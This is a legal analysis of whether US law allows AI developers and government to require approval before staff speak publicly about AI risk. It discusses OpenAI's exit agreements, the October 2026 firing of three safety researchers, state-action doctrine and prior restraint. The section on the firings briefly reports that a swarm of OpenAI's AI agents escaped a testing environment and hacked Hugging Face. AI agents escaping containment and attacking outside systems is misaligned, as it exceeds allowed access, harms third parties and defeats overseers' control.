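# Legal limits on pre-clearance rules for what AI developers' staff say about AI risks

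## Pre-clearance rules at AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers who study how these systems could cause harm. Some of these researchers want to tell the public what they have found or what they fear, and their employers often want a say in whether and how they do it. A pre-clearance rule requires workers to get approval before making statements to outsiders. US federal agencies have used such rules for decades, especially for people who handle secrets, but little is public about their use at AI developers. Whether American law permits a pre-clearance rule depends first on who imposes it. A government body must justify the rule under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, while a private company usually does not have to and is limited mainly by statutes.

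Under a pre-clearance rule, the offense is speaking without permission. Whether an essay breaks the rule depends on whether a manager approved the text, not on whether it is accurate or damaging. Other restrictions on workers' speech operate differently. A nondisclosure agreement is a promise to keep certain information secret, and it doesn't require permission to speak about anything else. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize the company, even if the criticism is true and based only on newspaper reports. Discipline after the fact penalizes a worker, up to dismissal, for something already said.

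Many confidentiality agreements work as pre-clearance rules because they forbid "unauthorized" disclosure, so workers must get permission before disclosing anything the company counts as confidential. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, a former OpenAI employee explained that the nondisclosure agreement already covers criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information.

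### Constitution, statute and contract

In the US, statutes must comply with the Constitution, valid federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and courts will not enforce a contract term that a statute forbids. The First Amendment, however, restrains only conduct attributable to government, which lawyers call state action. A private employer can therefore write into a contract a restriction on speech that Congress could never enact, unless a statute forbids it. Most American workers are also employed "at will", meaning either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute, a contract or a settled public policy rules out that reason. The labor code in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, includes this default. An at-will employer hardly needs a written pre-clearance rule, since it can dismiss someone for an unwelcome statement even if they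 broke no clause. The dismissed worker then has to find a law that makes the reason unlawful.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented restriction on speech at an AI developer was a non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, which the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on in Vox in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's description of the agreement, which forbade former staff to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or even to admit that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Technology workers often receive a large part of their pay in shares. A California employment lawyer, quoted by Vox and then by Business Insider, called a threat of this kind "egregious and unusual".

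Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign. His equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, or roughly $1.7 to $2 million by press estimates, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had taken on when he was hired, so refusing to sign left him free only to criticize the company without using its secrets.

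OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's article. In a May 23, 2024 memo seen by CNBC and reported by NBC Los Angeles, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as a release for a majority of past employees.

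Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and denied having known about the provision on cancelling equity. Vox responded with corporate documents from April 2023 that carried Altman's signature. A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, had accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. The declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it comes from one side of a bitter dispute.

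One signatory pointed out on LessWrong that the agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, so it was unclear whether OpenAI's release by email was legally binding. Another received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but, as far as this person could tell, not the duty to keep the agreement secret. This former employee therefore asked the human resources department for permission before mentioning the agreement, a small instance of pre-clearance, and the department agreed.

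Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones. The affair also led to the "Right to Warn" open letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and to a complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. But both companies changed course by choice. The legal publication Lawfare, quoted by AIWI, observed that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such contracts.

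### What OpenAI has put in writing

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer version on January 12, 2026. The policy applies to employees, interns, agents and the "extended workforce" of contractors. OpenAI (2026) states that staff are always free to take a concern to an outside government authority and need not notify the company in advance. Its examples of such authorities include the SEC, the National Labor Relations Board, Congress and the California Attorney General. The company also promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith.

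That list omits journalists, independent researchers and the general public. Only an appendix for staff in the European Union mentions that EU law may protect disclosure to the media, in narrow circumstances. In the main text, OpenAI's examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" and the use of communication channels that the company has not approved. The word "unauthorized" implies that someone can authorize disclosure, but the policy does not identify that person or set a standard or deadline for the decision.

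OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. It investigates reports of misconduct, acknowledging them within about two business days and normally giving an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, compliance staff consult experts and ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may refer the concern to senior leadership or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation and that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. A researcher who is still worried may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress, but the main text of the policy states no right to go to the press, outside researchers or the public. In AIWI's preliminary view, OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary and not legally binding.

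The policy does not tell staff how to handle interviews, papers or posts on social media. OpenAI refers them to its employee handbooks and a "Behavior Spec", but it has not published these with the policy. No AI developer appears to have published the text of its rules on media contact, research publication or social media. Most companies disclose little even about their whistleblowing rules. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of developers, xAI and Anthropic said they had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. After OpenAI revised its policy in 2026, AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy.

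Posts by OpenAI staff suggest that the company did not require approval for every public opinion about AI risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects posts from the weeks before the dismissals. Mikita Balesni, writing openly as an OpenAI employee, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent. Tomek Korbak wrote of being unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, but very happy to be allowed to say so. Someone at the company could have cleared these posts, but that seems unlikely.

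### The firings of October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conduct a limited inquiry, and Korbak was its main technical contact. METR published its findings in late August. On September 1 the news site The Information reported on the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI opened a leak investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had engaged for the inquiry.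 A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI fired all three.

In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also cited a breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the researchers' own letter, and said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. They gave no details, saying that employment matters are private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the decisions.

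The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but he received nothing in writing and points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a proposal on AI monitoring with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says she was dismissed over access to an executive's email, which the company had delegated to her and then failed to switch off when she asked. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, the three deny having been the source for The Information and write that internal policies for the Hugging Face inquiry were still being developed while they worked on it. Balesni believes that they lost their jobs for putting safety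 above the company's near-term interests, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts because the rules are not public. The policies can hardly have been both "clear" and still taking shape, and reading them would largely settle the question. Neither side describes a ban on public statements without approval. They disagree about who could authorize contact with outside experts, through which channel, and how far an authorization reached. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask the company for explicit rules on cooperation between its staff and outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess". Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. This is a secondhand claim from an interested party, but the fear would be reasonable under at-will employment. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives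 later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

OpenAI has since agreed to public clearance terms, though they apply to outsiders. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. According to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so publicly. OpenAI's published policy for its own staff doesn't state a ground for refusal, rule out any ground,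 or say that staff may disclose a refusal.

### Why employers want approval

Companies most often cite trade secrets as the reason for these rules. Under federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. The second condition gives companies a legal motive to review what staff publish, since a company that reviews nothing will find it harder to show a court that it took reasonable measures. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. Review before publication has an advantage over a nondisclosure agreement alone, because a researcher may misjudge what is sensitive and a disclosure cannot be undone. Balesni relied on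 his own judgment about what to remove. Written approval would have protected both him and the company, provided that someone had a duty to answer his request.

Security is a stronger argument for restricting what staff say. When it announced its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) justified its ban on revealing trade secrets by the technology's implications for US national security. The ban covers current and former employees but allows legally protected disclosures. Describing an exploitable flaw could also help attackers before anyone has repaired it. Neither concern requires developers to approve every statement. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in 2026, it told its employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. Staff can apply a rule like this without asking anyone.

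Companies also want to speak with one voice, because investors or regulators may take a researcher's post for the employer's position and act on it. OpenAI used a disclaimer to address the same problem when critics asked about the political donations of its president, Greg Brockman. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that employees may take part in politics in a personal capacity, and that when they do, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI". If that disclaimer is enough for a president's donations, it is hard to see why a researcher's essay would need prior approval just to prevent this confusion.

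When a company first sells shares to the public, the Securities Act of 1933 temporarily limits what it and people acting for it may say to promote them. The SEC can count publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an "offer", so lawyers usually tell staff to keep quiet until some weeks after trading begins. Anthropic was in this position in the fall of 2026. Out of concern about leaks, it told some of its 22 underwriters to put no more than four bankers on the deal, according to *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times. Its instructions to its own staff about public statements do not appear to be public. A personal warning about risk is not the promotion that the law is aimed at, but it might contradict the prospectus, which gives the company's lawyers a motive to read it first.

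After the offering, the concern shifts to insider trading, which Anthropic chose to address by restricting trades. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after two early opportunities to sell, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale in advance. The policy is meant to let executives discuss sensitive matters with staff more openly.

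### One rule in four settings

Suppose that the rule is this: "Staff and contractors must obtain approval before any public statement about AI safety." It is an invented rule, broader than anything known to be in force at OpenAI. It covers opinions as well as secrets, and it includes no named approver, no standard for refusal and no time limit. A researcher wants to publish three things:

- (a) The essay: an argument about AI risk drawn entirely from public sources. It reveals nothing confidential, and the only employer's reason that clearly applies is the wish for one company voice.
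- (b) The monitoring post: a statement that the organization's internal monitoring of its AI systems is weak, without technical detail. The researcher knows this from work, so a broad nondisclosure agreement would probably cover it. An attacker would learn little from it, and the public might learn a good deal.
- (c) The exploit post: the details of a flaw that others could use. Secrecy and security both weigh against publication, at least until someone has fixed the flaw.

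The same rule can come about in four ways:

- The private developer adopts it alone. No official has asked for it, and it rests on contract and on the company's power to dismiss.
- A federal AI testing agency imposes it on its own workforce. The researcher is a public employee and the approver is a government official.
- A developer imposes it under a classified contract. The researcher works for a company but has had access to government secrets, and has signed undertakings to get that access.
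- A developer imposes it because a law or an official orders it to. The rule appears in the company's handbook, while the decision came from government.

In each setting, a researcher who posts without clearance may be fired. The threat of criminal charges is greatest under the classified contract, if the post contains secrets. A rule that the government compels a company to adopt is the hardest for outsiders to recognize, because an official can pressure the company by phone and leave no written order.

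## When the Constitution binds a private company's speech rule

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Supreme Court reads it, together with the Fourteenth Amendment, as a limit on every level of American government. If a developer decides on its own to dismiss a researcher over an essay on AI risk, a First Amendment claim against the company fails because the company is not the government. The court does not consider whether the essay mattered to the public or whether the company's rule made sense.

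The usual authority is Hudgens v. NLRB (1976). Strikers from a shoe company's warehouse picketed outside one of its shops in a mall near Atlanta, and the mall's manager threatened them with arrest for trespass. The Supreme Court held that the picketers had no First Amendment right against the mall's owner, but added that a statute may protect speakers from a private company even where the Constitution does not. It sent the dispute back to the National Labor Relations Board, which ruled for the picketers under labor law. Workers at AI developers are in much the same position, and their better claims come from statutes, such as the Connecticut law that extends free-speech rights to private workplaces.

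Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019) describes when the First Amendment binds a private party. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The nonprofit aired a film by two producers that criticized it, then suspended them, and they sued under the First Amendment. By five votes to four, the Court held that the nonprofit was not a state actor, meaning a private party whose conduct counts as the government's. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion said that a private party becomes a state actor in a few situations, such as when it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels its action, or when the government acts jointly with it. Neither carrying other people's programs nor operating under detailed state regulation made the nonprofit a state actor.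 Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city had a legal interest in the channels and had appointed the nonprofit to run them on its behalf.

Government money does not make a company a state actor either. In Rendell-Baker v. Kohn (1982), teachers claimed that a private school had fired them for their speech. The school got nearly all its pupils from state referrals and at least 90 percent of its budget from public funds. The Court still found no state action, because no official had compelled or influenced the firings. An AI developer with large Pentagon contracts is further from being a state actor than that school was.

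Kavanaugh defended this limit on the First Amendment's reach as a protection for private liberty. If the amendment bound employers, a newspaper could not easily dismiss a columnist for writing what its owner rejects, and a campaign group might have to keep a spokesman who opposes its cause. The objection is that private power over speech can be as complete as a government's. A handful of companies know things about frontier AI systems that nobody else can report, and the Constitution leaves them free to keep their staff quiet. This is a good reason for legislation, but the Court has shown little interest in accepting it as a constitutional argument.

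### Private property that works like a town

The oldest exception concerns a company's pre-clearance rule. Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, belonged to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. It had streets, sewers, shops and a company-paid deputy sheriff. Notices in the shops forbade solicitation without written permission. When Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, tried to hand out religious literature on the sidewalk, company staff told her that she needed a permit and would not get one. She refused to leave, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. In Marsh v. Alabama (1946), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that an owner who opens property to the public as a town must respect the constitutional rights of the people who use it.

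A researcher who wanted to rely on this case against an employer would have to establish three things:

1. The developer runs something equivalent to a town.
2. The pre-clearance rule restricts speech in that place.
3. The reasoning protects a worker from an employer as well as a visitor from a landowner.

Lloyd v. Tanner (1972) makes it very hard to show that a private company's property is equivalent to a town. Opponents of the Vietnam War had handed out leaflets in a large mall in Portland, Oregon, until security guards made them leave. The Court held, five to four, that inviting the public in to shop does not turn a mall into a municipality. In 1976, Hudgens v. NLRB confirmed that an earlier decision protecting pickets at a mall no longer applied. An office campus, which the public cannot normally enter, is less like the company town of Chickasaw than a mall is. In Prager University v.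 Google (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to treat YouTube as a town square, which weakens any argument that a developer's products have become one.

The second premise is factually wrong because pre-clearance rules mostly cover interviews, papers and posts that appear outside company property. No Supreme Court decision supports the third premise.

California gives speakers on private land more protection. Its Supreme Court held that the state constitution protected high school students who were collecting signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism at the PruneYard, a private shopping center. In PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins (1980), the US Supreme Court let that ruling stand, finding that it violated neither the owner's property rights nor the owner's freedom of speech. The case is unlikely to help a researcher who has lost a job over an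 online essay, even though most leading American AI developers have their headquarters in California. It gives members of the public access to places that a landowner has opened to them for gathering, and later California decisions have kept it to such places, while the researcher is not asking for access.

A California appeals court dealt with dismissal more directly in Grinzi v. San Diego Hospice Corp. (2004). A worker said the hospice had dismissed her for belonging to an investment group that the hospice considered an illegal pyramid scheme. She argued that the dismissal violated the public policy behind the First Amendment. The court rejected the argument because that policy restrains the government, not private employers. The company-town exception therefore doesn't help in any of the four settings, and a researcher at a federal testing agency doesn't need it because the employer is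 already the government.

### When a court enforces the promise

A more promising argument is that courts are part of government, so the state restricts speech when a judge orders someone to keep a promise of silence, even a private one.

In Shelley v. Kraemer (1948), the US Supreme Court held that a private agreement among homeowners not to sell to Black buyers did not itself violate the Constitution, but that a state court's order enforcing it did. The Shelleys, a Black family, had bought a house in St. Louis covered by the agreement. Neighbors sued to keep them out, and Missouri's highest court enforced the agreement. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would subject every contract to constitutional review once one side sued, and courts have seldom applied it beyond racial discrimination.

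In some speech cases, the Supreme Court has treated court judgments between private parties as state action. It did so with a libel judgment in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) and again in Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991), though the speakers lost in Cohen. Dan Cohen, who worked for a Republican campaign in Minnesota, had given reporters damaging court records about an opposing candidate in return for a promise of confidentiality. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job and sued for damages. The Court held, five to four, that Minnesota could make the newspapers pay, because the law on keeping promises applies to everyone and does not single out speech. It called any restriction on publishing the truth "self-imposed". Justice David Souter's dissent supports a researcher's case better. He argued that a general law can still burden speech, and that courts should weigh the public's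 interest in the information even when the speaker has promised not to reveal it.

A developer that sues a former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement brings the First Amendment into the case, but under Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991) it may well win damages. The employee can argue that Cohen involved payment after publication, while an order not to publish is a prior restraint, which courts view with much greater suspicion. The employee can also deny having validly given up the right to speak. In the federal appeals court that covers California, a waiver of First Amendment rights requires clear and convincing evidence that the person gave it knowingly, voluntarily and intelligently. Courts have been quick to enforce confidentiality promises made to the government, as in Snepp v. United States (1980).

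The main weakness of the argument is that employers rarely need a judge to enforce their rules. A company can dismiss an at-will worker without going to court, and OpenAI could have carried out its 2024 threat to cancel vested equity the same way. The worker would then have to sue, and the constitutional claim would fail because there was no state action. Judicial enforcement therefore matters for a private developer only when the company asks a court for damages or an order, or to confirm an arbitrator's decision.

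### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties agree to let someone other than a judge decide their dispute. Many employment agreements require it, so an arbitrator may consider a worker's promise of silence long before a court does. A current case against Meta raises the question of whether the First Amendment limits what an arbitrator can order.

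Sarah Wynn-Williams directed global public policy at Facebook (now Meta) until the company dismissed her in 2017. Her severance agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and its executives and sent disputes to arbitration. Meta's lawyers say she accepted these terms in return for $780,000, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Wynn-Williams (2026), however, says in *Complaint* that she had to sign to recover more than $300,000 in business expenses or keep her family's health coverage.

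In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta employee, was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's leaders of sexual harassment and other misconduct. Most of the public detail about what happened next comes from her own *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On March 6 Meta wrote to her publishers, threatening a defamation claim and demanding to review the book before publication. The next day it applied for emergency arbitration under her severance agreement. By her account, Meta sent notice to an email address she had not used in years, and she missed the hearing. On March 12, the day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop making disparaging, critical or detrimental comments about Meta, to retract earlier ones, and to stop promoting the book "on a book tour or otherwise". He had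 no power over the publishers, who had not signed the agreement, and the book became a bestseller.

Her lawyers' constitutional argument has four steps:

1. Under the arbitration rules that the severance agreement adopted, an arbitrator may grant only relief that a court could have granted.
2. A court could not have banned this speech without first finding that the Constitution did not protect it, and the arbitrator made no such finding.
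3. An arbitrator cannot enforce an order. Only a court can, and a court's enforcement is state action under the Shelley ruling.
4. The arbitrator therefore exceeded his powers, which is a ground for setting an award aside under the Federal Arbitration Act, and no court may enforce the order.

The first step is the most useful for other workers because it does not depend on state action. It applies the constitutional limit through the contract, in which the parties agreed that the arbitrator would have only a court's powers. Meta's best reply is that Wynn-Williams also agreed to the non-disparagement clause, and that a court may hold people to their promises, as the Supreme Court did with the newspapers in the Cohen case. Wynn-Williams answers that the order is wider than her promise, because the clause allowed non-disparaging, good-faith opinions offered in the course of later work, while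 the ban on promoting the book had no such exception.

The order affected Wynn-Williams without any court enforcing it. In March 2026 Meta asked the arbitrator now handling the case to penalize her $1,500 for each alleged breach. The request concerned public appearances at which she says she mentioned neither Meta nor the book. Meta's underlying claim seeks $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement. The arbitrator then advised that she would violate the order by choosing to appear at any event where she should know that the book will be on sale and that her presence will probably help sell it. When her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary event in Britain, he declined to say, and she sat on the stage there in silence. Wynn-Williams says Meta responded by seeking further penalties, arguing that press coverage of her silence had raised sales, and by asking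 for a list of her future appearances. Meta told reporters that the ban was "an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone".

She sued in federal court in California on June 25, 2026, also arguing that a 2022 statute on sexual harassment disputes made the arbitration clause unenforceable. Meta called the suit her latest attempt to get around the agreed procedure, according to *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga* on the Czech news site CzechCrunch. On September 4 the judge ruled against her, finding that she had waived her challenge in court by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the order violated the First Amendment. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, and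 no outcome appears to be public.

So far, the case is a weak precedent on speech. It shows more clearly that a researcher who receives such an order and wants a judge to rule on the constitutional question should go to court before spending months on discovery and motions in front of the arbitrator.

### Pressure from officials

Government can also silence a researcher by pressuring the employer. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited to find out what he had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the distributor withdrew the titles. The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the scheme was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The publishers could win even though the commission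 had threatened the distributor, not them. A researcher whose employer gives in to an official is in the same position as those publishers.

Officials may ask, argue and criticize. Blum v. Yaretsky (1982) set the test that still largely applies. Private nursing homes had decided to move Medicaid patients to less intensive care, and the patients sued state officials, claiming the moves violated their constitutional rights. The Court refused to hold the state responsible. A private decision becomes the government's only if officials used coercive power or gave such "significant encouragement" that the law must treat the choice as theirs. Approving of the decision or paying for it is not enough.

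In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Court applied the coercion rule to a regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, had pressed insurers to drop it. The complaint said that in a private meeting she told the insurer Lloyd's she would be less interested in its unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this account, if true, described a First Amendment violation. They considered the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she had mentioned adverse consequences, with no single factor being decisive.

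A researcher must then show that government pressure caused the company to restrict their speech. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), states and social media users argued that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled against them because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own moderation policies, was the likely cause of the removals. AI developers have many reasons of their own to keep staff quiet, so a developer could similarly argue that government pressure did not cause its speech rule.

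Where a law requires the rule, these difficulties mostly disappear. Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989) concerned federal regulations on drug and alcohol testing of workers by private railroads. The Court treated the testing as government conduct, including tests that the regulations allowed but did not require, because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made plain that it wanted them. Skinner was about searches, not speech, but its reasoning carries over well. If Congress or an agency told developers to clear their staff's statements about AI safety, the rule would be state action even if it appeared in a company handbook. This covers the fourth setting, in which the government orders the rule. It may also cover the first if a company adopted an apparently voluntary rule because an official threatened it over the phone.

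### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' models had found weaknesses in methods that protect online communication. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had been working with the government since then, "including close consultation on what to disclose and when". They ruled out an immediate threat to the public. According to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography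 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), they also wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they appeared to confirm that their own tests were continuing.

There are no reports that either company has forbidden staff to speak publicly about the subject. If one now did, and dismissed a researcher for an essay arguing that AI threatens encryption, whether that was state action would depend on several facts that are not public.

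By all accounts, the agency asked for a pause in research or for smaller teams, not for staff to stay silent. A company that responded by banning public comment would have gone further than the request, and the ban would look like its own decision. A note from the agency asking the company to keep its staff from discussing the subject would change this.

**Did the request carry a threat?** The NSA does not license AI companies, and nothing public suggests that it mentioned consequences. The researcher would point to the NSA's parent, the Defense Department. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) recounts that earlier in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum to let the Pentagon use its technology for "all lawful uses" and declared the company a "supply chain risk", a rare label for an American firm. A developer that remembers this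 might hear a threat in a polite request. But that dispute was about military use, and under the Vullo ruling what the official said and could do matters more than a company's general nervousness. The joint statement also weakens the researcher's claim, since companies that publicly argue against slowing down do not look coerced.

OpenAI's conduct in June shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company would have acted the same way without the government's involvement. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House, citing security, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The Information reported that Altman told staff the request was the reason for the limited release, but also that a limited release was the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible.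 A court deciding whether the request caused the limited release would have evidence on both sides. On cryptography, the companies have an obvious motive of their own to hold back, because publishing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers.

The researcher could also argue joint action, the third of Kavanaugh's exceptions, which does not require a threat. The companies' phrase about consulting on what to disclose matters more here than the request for a pause. Consultation leaves the decision with the company, but the government would be taking part in the decision if the agency could veto a paper, or if its officials sat with managers and marked which staff statements could go out. Proving joint action would be difficult without the messages between the agency and the companies, which an outsider would probably see only if a lawsuit reached discovery.

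A researcher who proved state action could still lose, because the government could try to justify the restriction. It would have a far stronger case for restricting a post that explains how to exploit a weakness than for restricting the essay. Remedies are limited too. The Supreme Court held in Egbert v. Boule (2022) that people cannot sue individual federal officers for damages over retaliation against their speech. The law does allow people to sue state officials such as Vullo for damages, but an appeals court decided in 2025 that she was immune. A researcher could ask a judge to order the NSA to stop pressing the company, but that order would not require the company to give the job back.

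## The doctrine of prior restraint

A researcher who can show that government is behind a pre-clearance rule still has to show that the rule is unconstitutional. The main argument is that the rule is a prior restraint, meaning a government measure that blocks speech in advance or requires permission for it. US courts presume such measures are invalid, sometimes even when the government could lawfully punish the same words after publication.

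This preference comes from England, where printing anything legally required approval from state or church authorities until the licensing system expired in 1695, according to the Congressional Research Service text in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that press freedom consisted in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". In his view, people could print what they liked but had to take the consequences. American critics objected that this freedom would be worth little if officials could jail a publisher for harmless articles, and US law now limits punishment too. Courts are still especially suspicious of advance restraints.

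In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court gave practical reasons for the suspicion of prior restraint. A prosecutor has to choose a case and prove it, while under a censorship system the applicant carries the initial burden. Because a censor's business is to censor, he is likely to care less about free expression than an independent court would. Maryland's record supported this, since the state's highest court had overturned its film board in every reported appeal. If an appeal is slow or costly, the censor's refusal is final in practice. Punishment afterwards also lets the public hear the statement and judge whether the government was right to object.

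An office that gives advice on request offers the same certainty as a pre-clearance rule, but doesn't make it an offense to speak without asking first. A researcher might prefer a quick ruling on a draft to the risk of ruinous penalties after publication, and such an office could provide one.

### Injunctions and licensing schemes

A prior restraint is usually an injunction or a licensing scheme. To get an injunction, the government asks a judge to forbid a particular publication, and anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court. Under a licensing scheme, a class of people must apply to an official before they speak, and speaking without a license is itself an offense. A government-imposed pre-clearance rule is a licensing scheme for workers' speech.

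Under Freedman, a person prosecuted for ignoring a licensing law can challenge it even if they never applied for a license. By contrast, someone charged with contempt for defying an injunction usually cannot challenge the injunction in their defense. In Walker v. City of Birmingham (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders because they had marched in breach of a court order instead of first asking a court to lift it.

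### What the government must show to stop a publication

Minnesota once had a law that let courts shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. In 1927 a county attorney used it against The Saturday Press, an antisemitic Minneapolis paper that accused the police chief of graft and illicit dealings with gangsters. The state did not have to prove the accusations false. A judge permanently barred the publisher, Jay Near, from producing any periodical of that kind, and he could be jailed for a year if he violated the order.

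In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The dissenters thought that only a licensing system run by officials counted as a prior restraint. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied for the majority that Near could publish again only if he satisfied a judge about the new material, and that this was "of the essence of censorship". Hughes allowed exceptions for obscenity, incitement to violence and, in wartime, newspaper reports of troopships' sailing dates or the location of troops. He left open how far courts may block publications to protect private rights, so the decision does not settle whether a developer can get an order against a former employee who is about to reveal trade secrets.

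Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, in New York Times Co. v. United States (1971), four days after hearing argument. Its joint opinion is three paragraphs long and holds only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint. All nine justices also wrote separately.

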